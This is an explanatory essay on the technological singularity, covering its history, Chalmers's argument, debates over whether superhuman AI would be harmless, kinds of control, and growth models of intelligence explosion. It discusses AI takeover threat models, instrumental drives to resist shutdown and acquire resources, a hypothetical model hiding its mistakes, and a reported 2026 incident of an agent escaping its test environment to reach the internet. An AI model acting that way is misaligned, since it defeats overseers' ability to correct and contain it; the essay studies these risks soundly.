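# The technological singularity: why it might not seem threatening, and whether it is worth trying to control

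## What the singularity is and what controlling it could mean

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Most accounts rest on a feedback loop. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine more intelligent than its designers could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Nobody has shown that this will happen. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have argued about it since the 1950s, and the word now has several meanings, some of them quite modest.

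### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann* (1958), a memorial essay by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam about his friend, a fellow mathematician and pioneer of game theory and computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit as x gets close to it. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, which doesn't mention intelligent machines.

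The idea of a machine smarter than people has a separate history. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, warning in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. The statistician I. J. Good (1959) described in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* how this could happen. People could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962) explained in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had yet happened in any science.

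Three years later, Good (1965) gave his best-known statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

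People who quote the passage often leave out the condition, as a Gizmodo article pointed out. The condition is odd because Good expected the machine itself to tell people how to control it, which helps only if it is already fairly docile. He also wanted the machine built soon, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, connected von Neumann's word with Good's machine. In his online *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dates his first printed piece on the singularity to January 1983, in *Omni* magazine. He gave a fuller account in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. There he remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence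 of the singularity. He reasoned from evolution that animals adapt little faster than natural selection works, while people can run through "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would leave people roughly as far behind as people have left the animals. Good had guessed in 1962 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive in 1978; Vinge said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

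Later writers often use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" interchangeably. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, use both for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that happens because each generation of machines helps to build a better one. The singularity is its supposed effect, a point beyond which people can no longer foresee events. The terms are worth keeping apart because someone could accept the idea of a modest intelligence explosion without accepting that it would lead to a singularity.

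### Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence

The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) wrote *The Singularity Controversy* for policy makers. He compared accounts of the singularity and concluded that all the careful ones share three ideas.

Acceleration means that some quantity grows at a rising rate, though writers disagree about whether that quantity is machine intelligence, the computation that a dollar buys, or economic output. Discontinuity means a turning point that people cannot see past. Eden likens it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which no light can reach an outside observer. The comparison is about what outsiders can know, not how fast the change happens. In the accounts he surveyed, the turning point lasts from a few hours to several decades. Superintelligence, in the case of AI, is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in almost every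 intellectual field, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. Eden expects the gap to be so wide that IQ scores would be meaningless.

It is possible to accept some of these ideas without the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose objection Eden considers powerful, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no special break, because on the scale of cosmic history smarter machines are one more step in a long rise of complexity. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way, but he also described it as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which keeps the acceleration and removes most of the discontinuity. Vinge would not call acceleration without superhuman intelligence a singularity, only a glut of technical riches.

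A superintelligence need not be a machine. Vinge also considered computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Eden blames much of the confusion in public debate on people mixing up the machine scenario, which writers usually fear, with the enhanced-human scenario, which they usually welcome. The dispute over control is mostly about machines.

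### From a level to a runaway

On the weakest reading, the singularity is just the threshold at which machines match or exceed people at intellectual work, above all at designing better machines. The claim that machines will pass this threshold leaves open what happens afterwards. Machines passed people at arithmetic long ago, and later at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, though Eden recalls that most experts had not expected those later wins so soon.

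Vinge meant something far stronger, an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" that might put humanity in a "Post-Human era" within a month or two of its start, or a day or two. Recursive self-improvement is supposed to take the world from the level to the runaway. In this feedback loop, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

In one turn of the loop, a company might start with an AI model, A, that can do the work of a competent research engineer. Its researchers ask A to find ways to train the next model with less computation. A reads the training code, proposes two hundred changes, tests each in a small experiment, and finds five that together give the same performance with 30% less computation. The company uses the saved computation for a bigger training run, which produces model B, somewhat more capable than A. The researchers then give B the same job. If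 B finds better changes than A did, or finds them in three weeks instead of six, the loop has begun to reinforce itself. The time one turn takes is the generation time.

In 1962, Good imagined a different path to the singularity. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at much greater expense one that matched a human baby, and then for a little more money one that matched a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

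Neither story guarantees a runaway. B's improvements are harder to find than A's were, because A has already made the easy ones, and the training run still needs chips, electricity and time. People also choose the goals in the example and could stop after any turn. Vinge's picture further requires that the gains from each turn outweigh the growing difficulty of the next, that the turns come faster than people can study the results, and that improvement continues far past the human level. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it had none. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

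### Four things that "control" can mean

Control, in the broad sense, is people's ability to decide whether, when and how to build such machines, what the machines aim at, and whether anyone can stop them. These are four rather different tasks, and the early writers disagreed about each of them.

People might try to prevent or delay the machines through laws, treaties or restraint among the builders. A milder form of this is pacing, which means slowing or staging development so that safeguards and institutions can keep up. Vinge thought competition made prevention hopeless, and Good had no reason to try it because he wanted the machine early.

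People might instead try what researchers call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. If engineers tell a system to raise a factory's output and it does so by disabling the safety cut-outs, it has followed their instruction but not their intention. In 1959 Good thought that the explosion could end in utopia or in the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Eden sees two obstacles. The makers have to settle which aims are right, and people's ideas of moral behaviour conflict. Then they have to establish that the program has those aims, and software engineers can seldom guarantee that a program does what they want, even when they can define it exactly.

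Another approach, confinement, limits what a machine can reach or affect without changing its aims. Its keepers might cut it off from every network or, in a proposal that Eden finds promising, allow it only to answer questions with yes or no. Wilks quotes a similar suggestion from Turing, "turning off the power at strategic moments". Confinement is usually combined with oversight, in which people, or tools they trust, check what an AI system does and correct it, because a confined machine is of little use until somebody examines its output. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" against a mind much faster than its keepers. Decades earlier, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) had raised a similar worry about oversight. He compared people in charge of fast machines to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react. They may have every right to criticise what the machine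 does and still be too slow for the criticism to matter.

It also matters who controls the machine. A machine that does what its owner intends, and stops whenever its owner asks, could still be a disaster for everybody the owner dislikes. In 1962 Good wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because he feared that several might come into conflict. He added that an American and a Russian machine might meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one, as a possible route to world government. Since the machines would be making that decision, it is unclear what the United Nations would still control.

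A person can think one of these kinds of control possible and another hopeless. Vinge thought neither prevention nor confinement would work, but he still held that people are free to set the initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, and admitted that the right push might be hard to identify. Two people can also both believe that the singularity can be controlled and disagree about what to do. One who doubts that anyone can align a superintelligence, but trusts governments to hold the technology back, will concentrate on delay, while one with the opposite beliefs will consider delay a waste of time.

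### The questions and the evidence

The dispute is over three questions. The first is whether the threshold is as harmless as it sounds. The second is whether people can control what follows, in any of the four senses. The third is whether control is worth its drawbacks, which might include delayed cures, government bans on research, or power concentrated in a few hands.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different questions. A philosopher can show by argument alone that a harmless-sounding level might have harmful consequences, or that a method of control has a gap, but not how fast anything would happen. Economists build growth models to estimate the speed. Their results are relevant to whether the singularity would be harmless and how long people would have to react, but not to what the machines would aim at. A mathematician can sometimes prove that no method of checking works for every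 program, but this does not rule out a method that works for a particular one.

Experiments on oversight bear directly on control, but researchers can run them only on existing systems. Observation of AI in real use has the same limit, but has the advantage that nobody staged the conditions. Prevention, delay and the question of who holds the controls depend on governments and companies, so the best evidence about them is historical, though there is no historical case of people confining a mind quicker than their own. Surveys record what people expect and want. Experts' forecasts are indirect evidence about machines, whereas the public's wishes count directly in deciding whether control's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. That decision also requires moral argument about how much present benefit people should give up for safety and whether it would be bad at all for machines to replace humanity.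 Settling those moral questions would not show whether control is feasible.

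## Why crossing the threshold sounds harmless, and the replies

Defined as a threshold, the singularity is only a comparison between people and machines, which can't itself hurt anyone. Several writers also give reasons to expect that machines past the threshold would be harmless. Their reasons differ enough that a good reply to one may not answer another.

### Machines have passed people before

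Nothing terrible happened when machines surpassed people at arithmetic, and people kept playing chess after machines surpassed them at that too. Anyone who expects the next crossing to be different needs to explain why. Chaisson's view that smarter machines bring no special break is the most general form of this argument, although it is not quite a promise of safety.

Chess is a less comforting precedent than it looks. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recounts how people first beat the programs, then the programs beat people, and for a short time a person working with a program beat a program alone. After that, the person added nothing. People still play chess because they want a contest between two humans, but that reason doesn't extend to most work, such as medical diagnosis, where patients want the correct answer whoever provides it.

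There is also a difference in kind. A better calculator can't design a better calculator, whereas a machine that is better at designing machines can. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this remark of Good's into an argument with separate premises, so that a doubter has to say which one is false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

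1. Before long there will be AI, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon afterwards be AI++, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers deliberately chose long timescales, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades, so that his argument wouldn't rest on anyone's forecast. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

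Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, and if engineers could simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation would count as AI. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so he can set aside whether the machine is conscious or really understands anything. A machine whose work looked superintelligent would transform the world either way.

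The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they train a learning algorithm, they can improve the algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers calls such a method extendible. Some methods are not extendible. A perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original, and ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but offers no obvious way to produce geniuses. Chalmers expects that even a non-extendible method would help researchers find an extendible one.

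The third premise is Good's explosion, and it needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as capable as the starting point. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, capability levels off about 21% above where it began, so machines keep improving machines without an explosion.

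Chalmers thinks the gains might even grow. He says small differences in people's design ability seem to produce large differences in what they design, and he contrasts Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. That is weak evidence for a claim about dozens of generations of machines. The philosopher David Thorstad later attacked this premise in particular, and economists have tried to quantify it with growth models.

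Another complaint is that the terms are too vague to argue with. According to an account published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, a listener at one of Chalmers's talks objected that he had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. His 2010 paper does define them, but the definitions rely on a single scale of intelligence for all systems, and Chalmers admits that the choice of scale matters. If an ability doubles with each generation, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time, so on a logarithmic scale each gain is a smaller proportion of the level already reached.

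His remedy is to drop the word "intelligence". Let *G*(*x*) be how good a system *x* is at some particular skill, such as programming, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest *G* of any system that *x* could build. Suppose that people can build a system AI₁ that programs better than they do, by a factor δ greater than 1. Suppose also that whenever one system in the sequence is some factor better than another at programming, the best system it can build is better by at least the same factor. Then AI₁ can build AI₂ with *G*(AI₂) ≥ δ*G*(AI₁), and in general

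*G*(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × *G*(people),

for as long as the two conditions hold. Chess skill fails the second condition, because a program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs. Programming might pass. Whether other abilities would rise along with it, such as doing science or waging war, is a further question, which Chalmers leaves open, though he suspects that enough of them would.

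Chalmers qualifies his conclusion with the phrase "absent defeaters." A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. It can be a circumstance, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, or a motive. People might lose interest or actively prevent the work, and an AI+ might decide that building its successor is against its interests. Chalmers considers motives the most likely obstacle. His argument therefore doesn't show that superintelligence is inevitable, and a successful ban would be consistent with it.

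Somebody who still finds the comparison with chess reassuring has to deny the proportionality thesis, or hold that machines will never get good enough at design for it to matter. People in the industry are not assuming that machines will stay that limited. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 458* (2026) that developers might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. Even so, the argument only supports the existence of a superintelligence and doesn't yet establish whether life with one would be bad.

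### A change too gradual to feel

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks that crossing the threshold would be good and that people will hardly notice it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that the world nevertheless looked much less strange than one might expect. He observed that people marvel when a program writes a good paragraph, but soon only wonder when it will write a good novel. He predicted that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He compared the loss of whole classes of jobs with the industrial revolution, after which people found new things to do and new things to want.

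This argument is worth taking seriously because Altman accepts the feedback loop. He describes researchers' use of AI to speed up AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and expects robots that build more robots. He disputes only that the change will come as a shock. He says an exponential curve looks vertical when you look forward and flat when you look back, but it is one smooth curve, and people adapt as they move along it.

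All of that can be true of a very fast change. Suppose that a laboratory's researchers do 100 units of work a year and its AI systems do 1, and that the machines' output doubles every six months while the researchers' stays the same. After two years the machines work at a rate of 16 units a year, which a manager could still regard as a useful extra. After three and a half years they have overtaken the researchers, at 128 units, and after five years they reach 1,024. The growth is smooth throughout. But a government that notices the problem at 32 units and takes two years to pass a law will be regulating a laboratory whose machines do 512 units a year, about five times as much as its researchers.

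Altman imagines faster progress than this, with AI doing a decade's research in a year, or even in a month. At the second rate, AI would do 240 years' worth of research at the old speed during the two years the same law takes to pass.

Zvi answered the essay passage by passage. He thought the present calm proves little, since the world would start to look strange only after superintelligence had been built. He also noted how little Altman was promising about the 2030s. People loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BCE, so they could still do both in a decade wildly different from this one. On adaptation, he replied that some changes leave nobody to adapt, because they kill people or take away what people need to live. Earlier inventions were tools that widened what people could do, and displaced workers moved on to new jobs, but a superintelligence would do the new jobs as well.

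Zvi's harshest remarks concern Altman's proposal to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widespread, with a lot of freedom for users. Zvi found this contradictory. If the systems act on what everybody collectively wants, it is unclear how much freedom any one user has, and Altman doesn't say who would settle the conflict. This criticism shows that Altman had given no grounds for expecting a gentle transition, but it doesn't show that the outcome would be bad, which Zvi mostly takes to be the default. He is more careful about timing. In *AI #194*, a later issue of his newsletter, he told readers to prepare for the world to "go crazy" in 2027, and also for the possibility that it would look mostly normal until 2029.

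Altman has since moved some way towards his critics. When he declared the singularity under way in July 2026, he still expected it to be hugely positive (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). In a post of 14 September he named two ways AI could go very badly: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could concentrate in one person or company (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). That month he also agreed with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that "we need to pace the frontier" (Republic World, *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*).

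By November Altman was warning that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He called handing it over a "terrible idea" in an interview that EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) summarised. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he said it would be "very bad" if companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four. The smooth curve of 2025 had been a reason to expect that people would cope with the next few years much as they had coped with the previous few.

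The largest change came on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. As NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains, OpenAI wants them because it thinks that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. According to the earlier 2025 essay, society could adapt once alignment was solved.

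OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. Laboratories can compare their models by this number, but it does not measure how dangerous a model is. OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. It has no obligation to keep that promise, whereas common standards would bind both OpenAI and its rivals.

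Altman is still optimistic about the pace of AI progress. At an Amazon conference in December, he spoke of a "new renaissance" and expected progress to accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He and Zvi can agree about how progress will accelerate. They disagree about whether people can respond as quickly, though Altman no longer relies on people adapting without help.

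Gradual change also makes the threshold hard to see. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said the singularity had not arrived because AI systems were not yet setting their own goals or sustaining themselves. If the change comes bit by bit, people can cite almost any new ability as evidence that it is happening, or almost any ordinary day as evidence that it isn't. Those who wait for a clear sign before acting may therefore never get one.

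### A tool that institutions absorb slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a better reason for calm than the shape of a curve. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but were still normal technologies in their sense. They distinguish between inventing a method, making products with it, and spreading those products through working life. The last stage is slow because organisations have to change before they benefit. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until decades later, when they redesigned the whole factory around many small motors.

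Hospitals, courts and banks have still more reasons to move slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades, leaving time to correct errors. They also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a clever system can do only what people allow, and that a growing share of human work would consist of directing and checking AI systems. Other industries already have methods for this, such as giving a program only the permissions its task requires.

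This is a stronger position than Altman's because it expects slow institutions to limit the pace of change, so people don't have to adapt as fast as the laboratories advance. Zvi agrees with some of this. He thinks life still seems normal largely because people don't use the AI they already have, or don't know what it can do. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that unused ability accumulates and the world could change quickly when people, or the machines themselves, begin to use it.

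Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that individuals often don't wait for their institutions. A doctor can consult a chatbot on her own phone long before her hospital has a policy. More fundamentally, the feedback loop doesn't depend on institutions like hospitals adopting AI. An AI company that uses its model to write training code develops, builds and uses the technology itself, so it can adopt an improvement on the day it finds it. The factory owners' forty-year delay has no obvious counterpart in that process. The company could finish its next generation of systems while most of the economy was still arranging staff training for the previous one.

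Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research has its own limits on speed, including slow experiments and the need for real-world data. They can also say that a very capable system is not much of a threat until someone puts it in charge of something. The second answer holds only while the system remains a tool that people choose when to use. Slow adoption by institutions would not delay a system that acts without being adopted, so this answer depends largely on whether AI systems could do that.

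### No hands and no ambition

In Discover's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, Kyle Munkittrick, a writer on bioethics, answers the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had warned that an advanced AI might remove the atmosphere in pursuit of its goals. Munkittrick thinks that it could not. He points out that in the *Terminator* films, the military immediately connects a new AI to its nuclear weapons and then gives it an army of robots. On a closed network, the same AI would have been stuck, and if it did launch the missiles, it would destroy its own power supply. He finds it absurd that clever scientists would let a program they had made trick them into releasing it. Even if they did, he argues, it would need factories and supply chains that ran without people.

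The physical part of this argument is sound. Electricity, chips and repairs still depend on human labour, and a machine that needed them would have a reason to keep people alive. But this is reassuring only while that dependence lasts. Munkittrick tells readers not to worry until robots do all the work in the economy, and Altman thinks that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off". A program also doesn't need robots if it can pay or persuade people to do physical work for it.

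An AI's owners also have little reason to keep it on a closed network. Chalmers argues that a machine with no effect on people would be pointless, because they could not even observe it, and that many of the benefits come from giving it access to the world. An AI would then hardly need to trick anyone, because it could truthfully describe the diseases it would cure if somebody connected it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and reached the internet, though the company was able to shut it down.

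Others accept that a machine might be able to do harm but doubt that it would want to. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In his view, humans have both because they evolved by natural selection in competition with one another, whereas engineers design machines and need not give them a desire for power. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued much the same in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), treating intelligence as a means to whatever aims a creature has and the urge to dominate as a separate product of evolution.

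Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had already accepted all of this in an earlier reply. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous, because almost any aim gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His list of subgoals that serve most aims includes staying in existence, keeping one's present aims, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources.

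Suppose somebody tells a machine to prove as many theorems as possible. It will prove more with more processors, and fewer if its owner switches it off or changes its aim to forecasting the weather. A machine that could foresee this would have a reason to get more processors and to stop its owner from doing either, even though it has no interest in ruling anybody. Munkittrick himself assumes that self-preservation would be a basic feature of any real artificial general intelligence. He offers this as reassurance, since it should deter the machine from starting a nuclear war, but it would also deter the machine from letting people turn it off.

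The July incident fits this pattern rather well. Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were trying to complete a task people had set them, and he took this as evidence that they were not independent minds. It is evidence against ambition, but Omohundro and Bostrom never said ambition was necessary.

Their argument applies only to systems that pursue an aim over a long period and can plan around obstacles. Continuing to run serves little purpose for a program that answers one question and has no further aim. Chalmers thinks machines of this kind, without goals or autonomy, might be a useful first step, though he expects people eventually to build machines with goals and autonomy too. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list by using decision theory to work out what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked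 at random. He found some tendency to preserve its desires and keep its options open, but no general tendency to gather resources.

Pinker and LeCun are therefore right that intelligence brings no urge to dominate, but this leaves more open than they think. The remaining disagreement is over whether companies will build systems that pursue long-term goals in the world, and whether those systems will treat human interference as another obstacle. Companies have a commercial incentive to build systems with long-term goals, because a machine that can run a project for a month is worth more than one that answers questions.

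### Cleverer and therefore kinder

None of this would matter much if a superintelligent machine were bound to be good. Chalmers traces this hope to Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and greater intelligence brings greater rationality, an intelligence explosion would lead to a morality explosion. The resulting machines would be far more moral than people as well as far more intelligent, and presumably benign. On this view, nobody needs to give the first machine good aims, because its descendants would work them out.

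David Hume held the opposite view, that a being could have any values at all, however rational it was. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom similarly argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which serves bad ends as effectively as good ones. For example, a chess engine scores positions and looks for moves that raise the score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the engine uses the same skill to lose.

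Unlike a chess engine, however, a being with general intelligence could presumably ask itself whether winning is worthwhile. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon base an objection on this in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people predict that machines will surpass humans at everything, they mean general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's aims and revise them. When they say that such a machine could have any aim, they mean only skill at finding ways to achieve an aim. A machine with general intelligence might not keep a foolish aim, and one with only the skill to achieve its aims might never become superintelligent.

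The objection is a good one against anyone who treats the independence of intelligence and aims as obvious. But a machine could reflect on its aim without arriving at a moral one. It could examine its aim of proving theorems, find no inconsistency in it, and carry on. Bostrom also allows for Kant's view. Even if a special kind of rationality brings morality with it, a machine might be extremely good at planning and engineering without having it. Chalmers makes a similar point. He sympathizes more with Hume, though he says he can't be certain.

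Even if Kant was right, a machine that used reason to revise its aims could reject the ones its makers had given it, which would make alignment harder. The morality it arrived at also need not favour humans. Chalmers thinks there is a case that replacing humans with other systems would be objectively good, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, although it would plainly be bad for the humans. A machine that valued all conscious life equally might have no special reason to protect humans.

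Bostrom's thesis, however, is about which combinations of intelligence and aims are possible, and it doesn't make a superintelligence with terrible aims likely. Engineers can reward some kinds of behaviour and discourage others, and a machine trained this way might end up with aims quite close to theirs. Even then, people might not be safe. Chalmers writes that if a powerful system valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

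## Growth models: how fast AI could improve after the threshold

A machine with slightly wrong aims need not cause a disaster if people find and correct the fault in time. How long they have depends on how fast the machine and its successors improve. Suppose a laboratory needs three months to discover that its latest model hides its mistakes. If the laboratory builds one model a year, it can change the training before it builds the next. If it builds one a week, and each model helps design the next, the laboratory will have built about a dozen successors to the faulty model by the time it discovers the problem.

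Economists and philosophers have tried to estimate how fast AI could improve after the threshold with growth models, most of which they adapted from theories about how research makes economies more productive.

### One exponent, three kinds of growth

Let A stand for how good AI is. In the simplest model, the rate at which A rises depends on A itself, because better systems do more of the research:

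dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p measures how strongly that speed depends on the present level, A. If A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^p.

When p is 1, every doubling of A takes the same time. This is exponential growth, like that of savings at a fixed interest rate. When p is below 1, A keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last, and when p is above 1, each doubling takes less time. The table gives the length of the first four doublings, in months, if the first takes a year.

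| p | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the previous one, so even infinitely many doublings take only about 41 months in total. In the model, A becomes infinite at that point, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote, a kind of singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord is not sure that anybody in the field expects this to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he treats the asymptote as a date before which something the model leaves out must limit growth. Growth could still follow the curve long enough for AI to improve enormously.

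When p is above 1, there is a simple formula for how long people have. Let g be the growth rate at the start, meaning the speed of improvement divided by A. The time until progress runs m times faster than it did at the start is

t = (1 − 1/m) / ((p − 1)g).

For example, if p = 1.5 and g = 1.1 a year (illustrative values), A is initially on course to triple in a year. Progress reaches ten times its original speed after 0.9/0.55, or about 1.6, years. It takes 11 months to reach twice its original speed, but only two months to go from ten times to a hundred times. A government that waited for progress to double in speed before acting would have used up more than half of the 1.6 years.

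The answer also depends heavily on p. With p = 1.1 and the same starting rate, the tenfold speed-up takes about eight years and requires A to rise ten-billion-fold, compared with a hundredfold when p is 1.5. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a forecast from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that efficiency can improve by between 6 and 16 powers of ten. At the low end of that range, growth with p = 1.1 would reach the limit before it was ten times as fast.

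### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research in 1995 that now underlies much of this work. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work or wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount to A every year, so its percentage growth halves whenever A doubles.

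With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β. That is below 1 if ideas get even slightly harder to find, so progress slows down. Technology had nevertheless grown exponentially, which Jones attributed to growth in the population and, with it, the number of researchers.

AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. Let A now measure efficiency, which is how much work a system gets out of a given amount of computing power. A company with computing power C then has research labour L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

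dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If the company buys no more chips, C is constant, and the equation has the same form as the simple model, with

p = 1 + λ − β.

The feedback loop adds λ to the exponent p, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, p is 1.2. If β is 0.9 instead, p is 0.8, and progress slows down even though machines do all the research.

Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, in which a company gets more and more researchers of the same quality. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. In that model, better technology produces more research work from each unit of computing power and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters because the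 tasks depend on one another, so even a million copies of a system that can't do one necessary task will have to wait for a person to do it.

### Whether ideas run out first

The philosopher David Thorstad made the best-known sceptical case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the hypothesis requires extremely fast growth for a very long time, and that anyone who predicts this needs correspondingly strong evidence. He sees several reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas get harder to find, a single step that nobody can speed up may hold back a whole process, and hardware has physical limits. Intelligence may also rise much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He doesn't think Chalmers's argument overcomes these objections.

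Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density every two years took over 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. This supports Thorstad's claim that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Over the four decades they studied, research effort doubled about four times and chip density doubled about twenty times. If the research workforce had grown in step with chip density, as an AI workforce might grow with its own efficiency, returns like those would have been more than enough for acceleration. These figures somewhat overstate the case for acceleration, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people.

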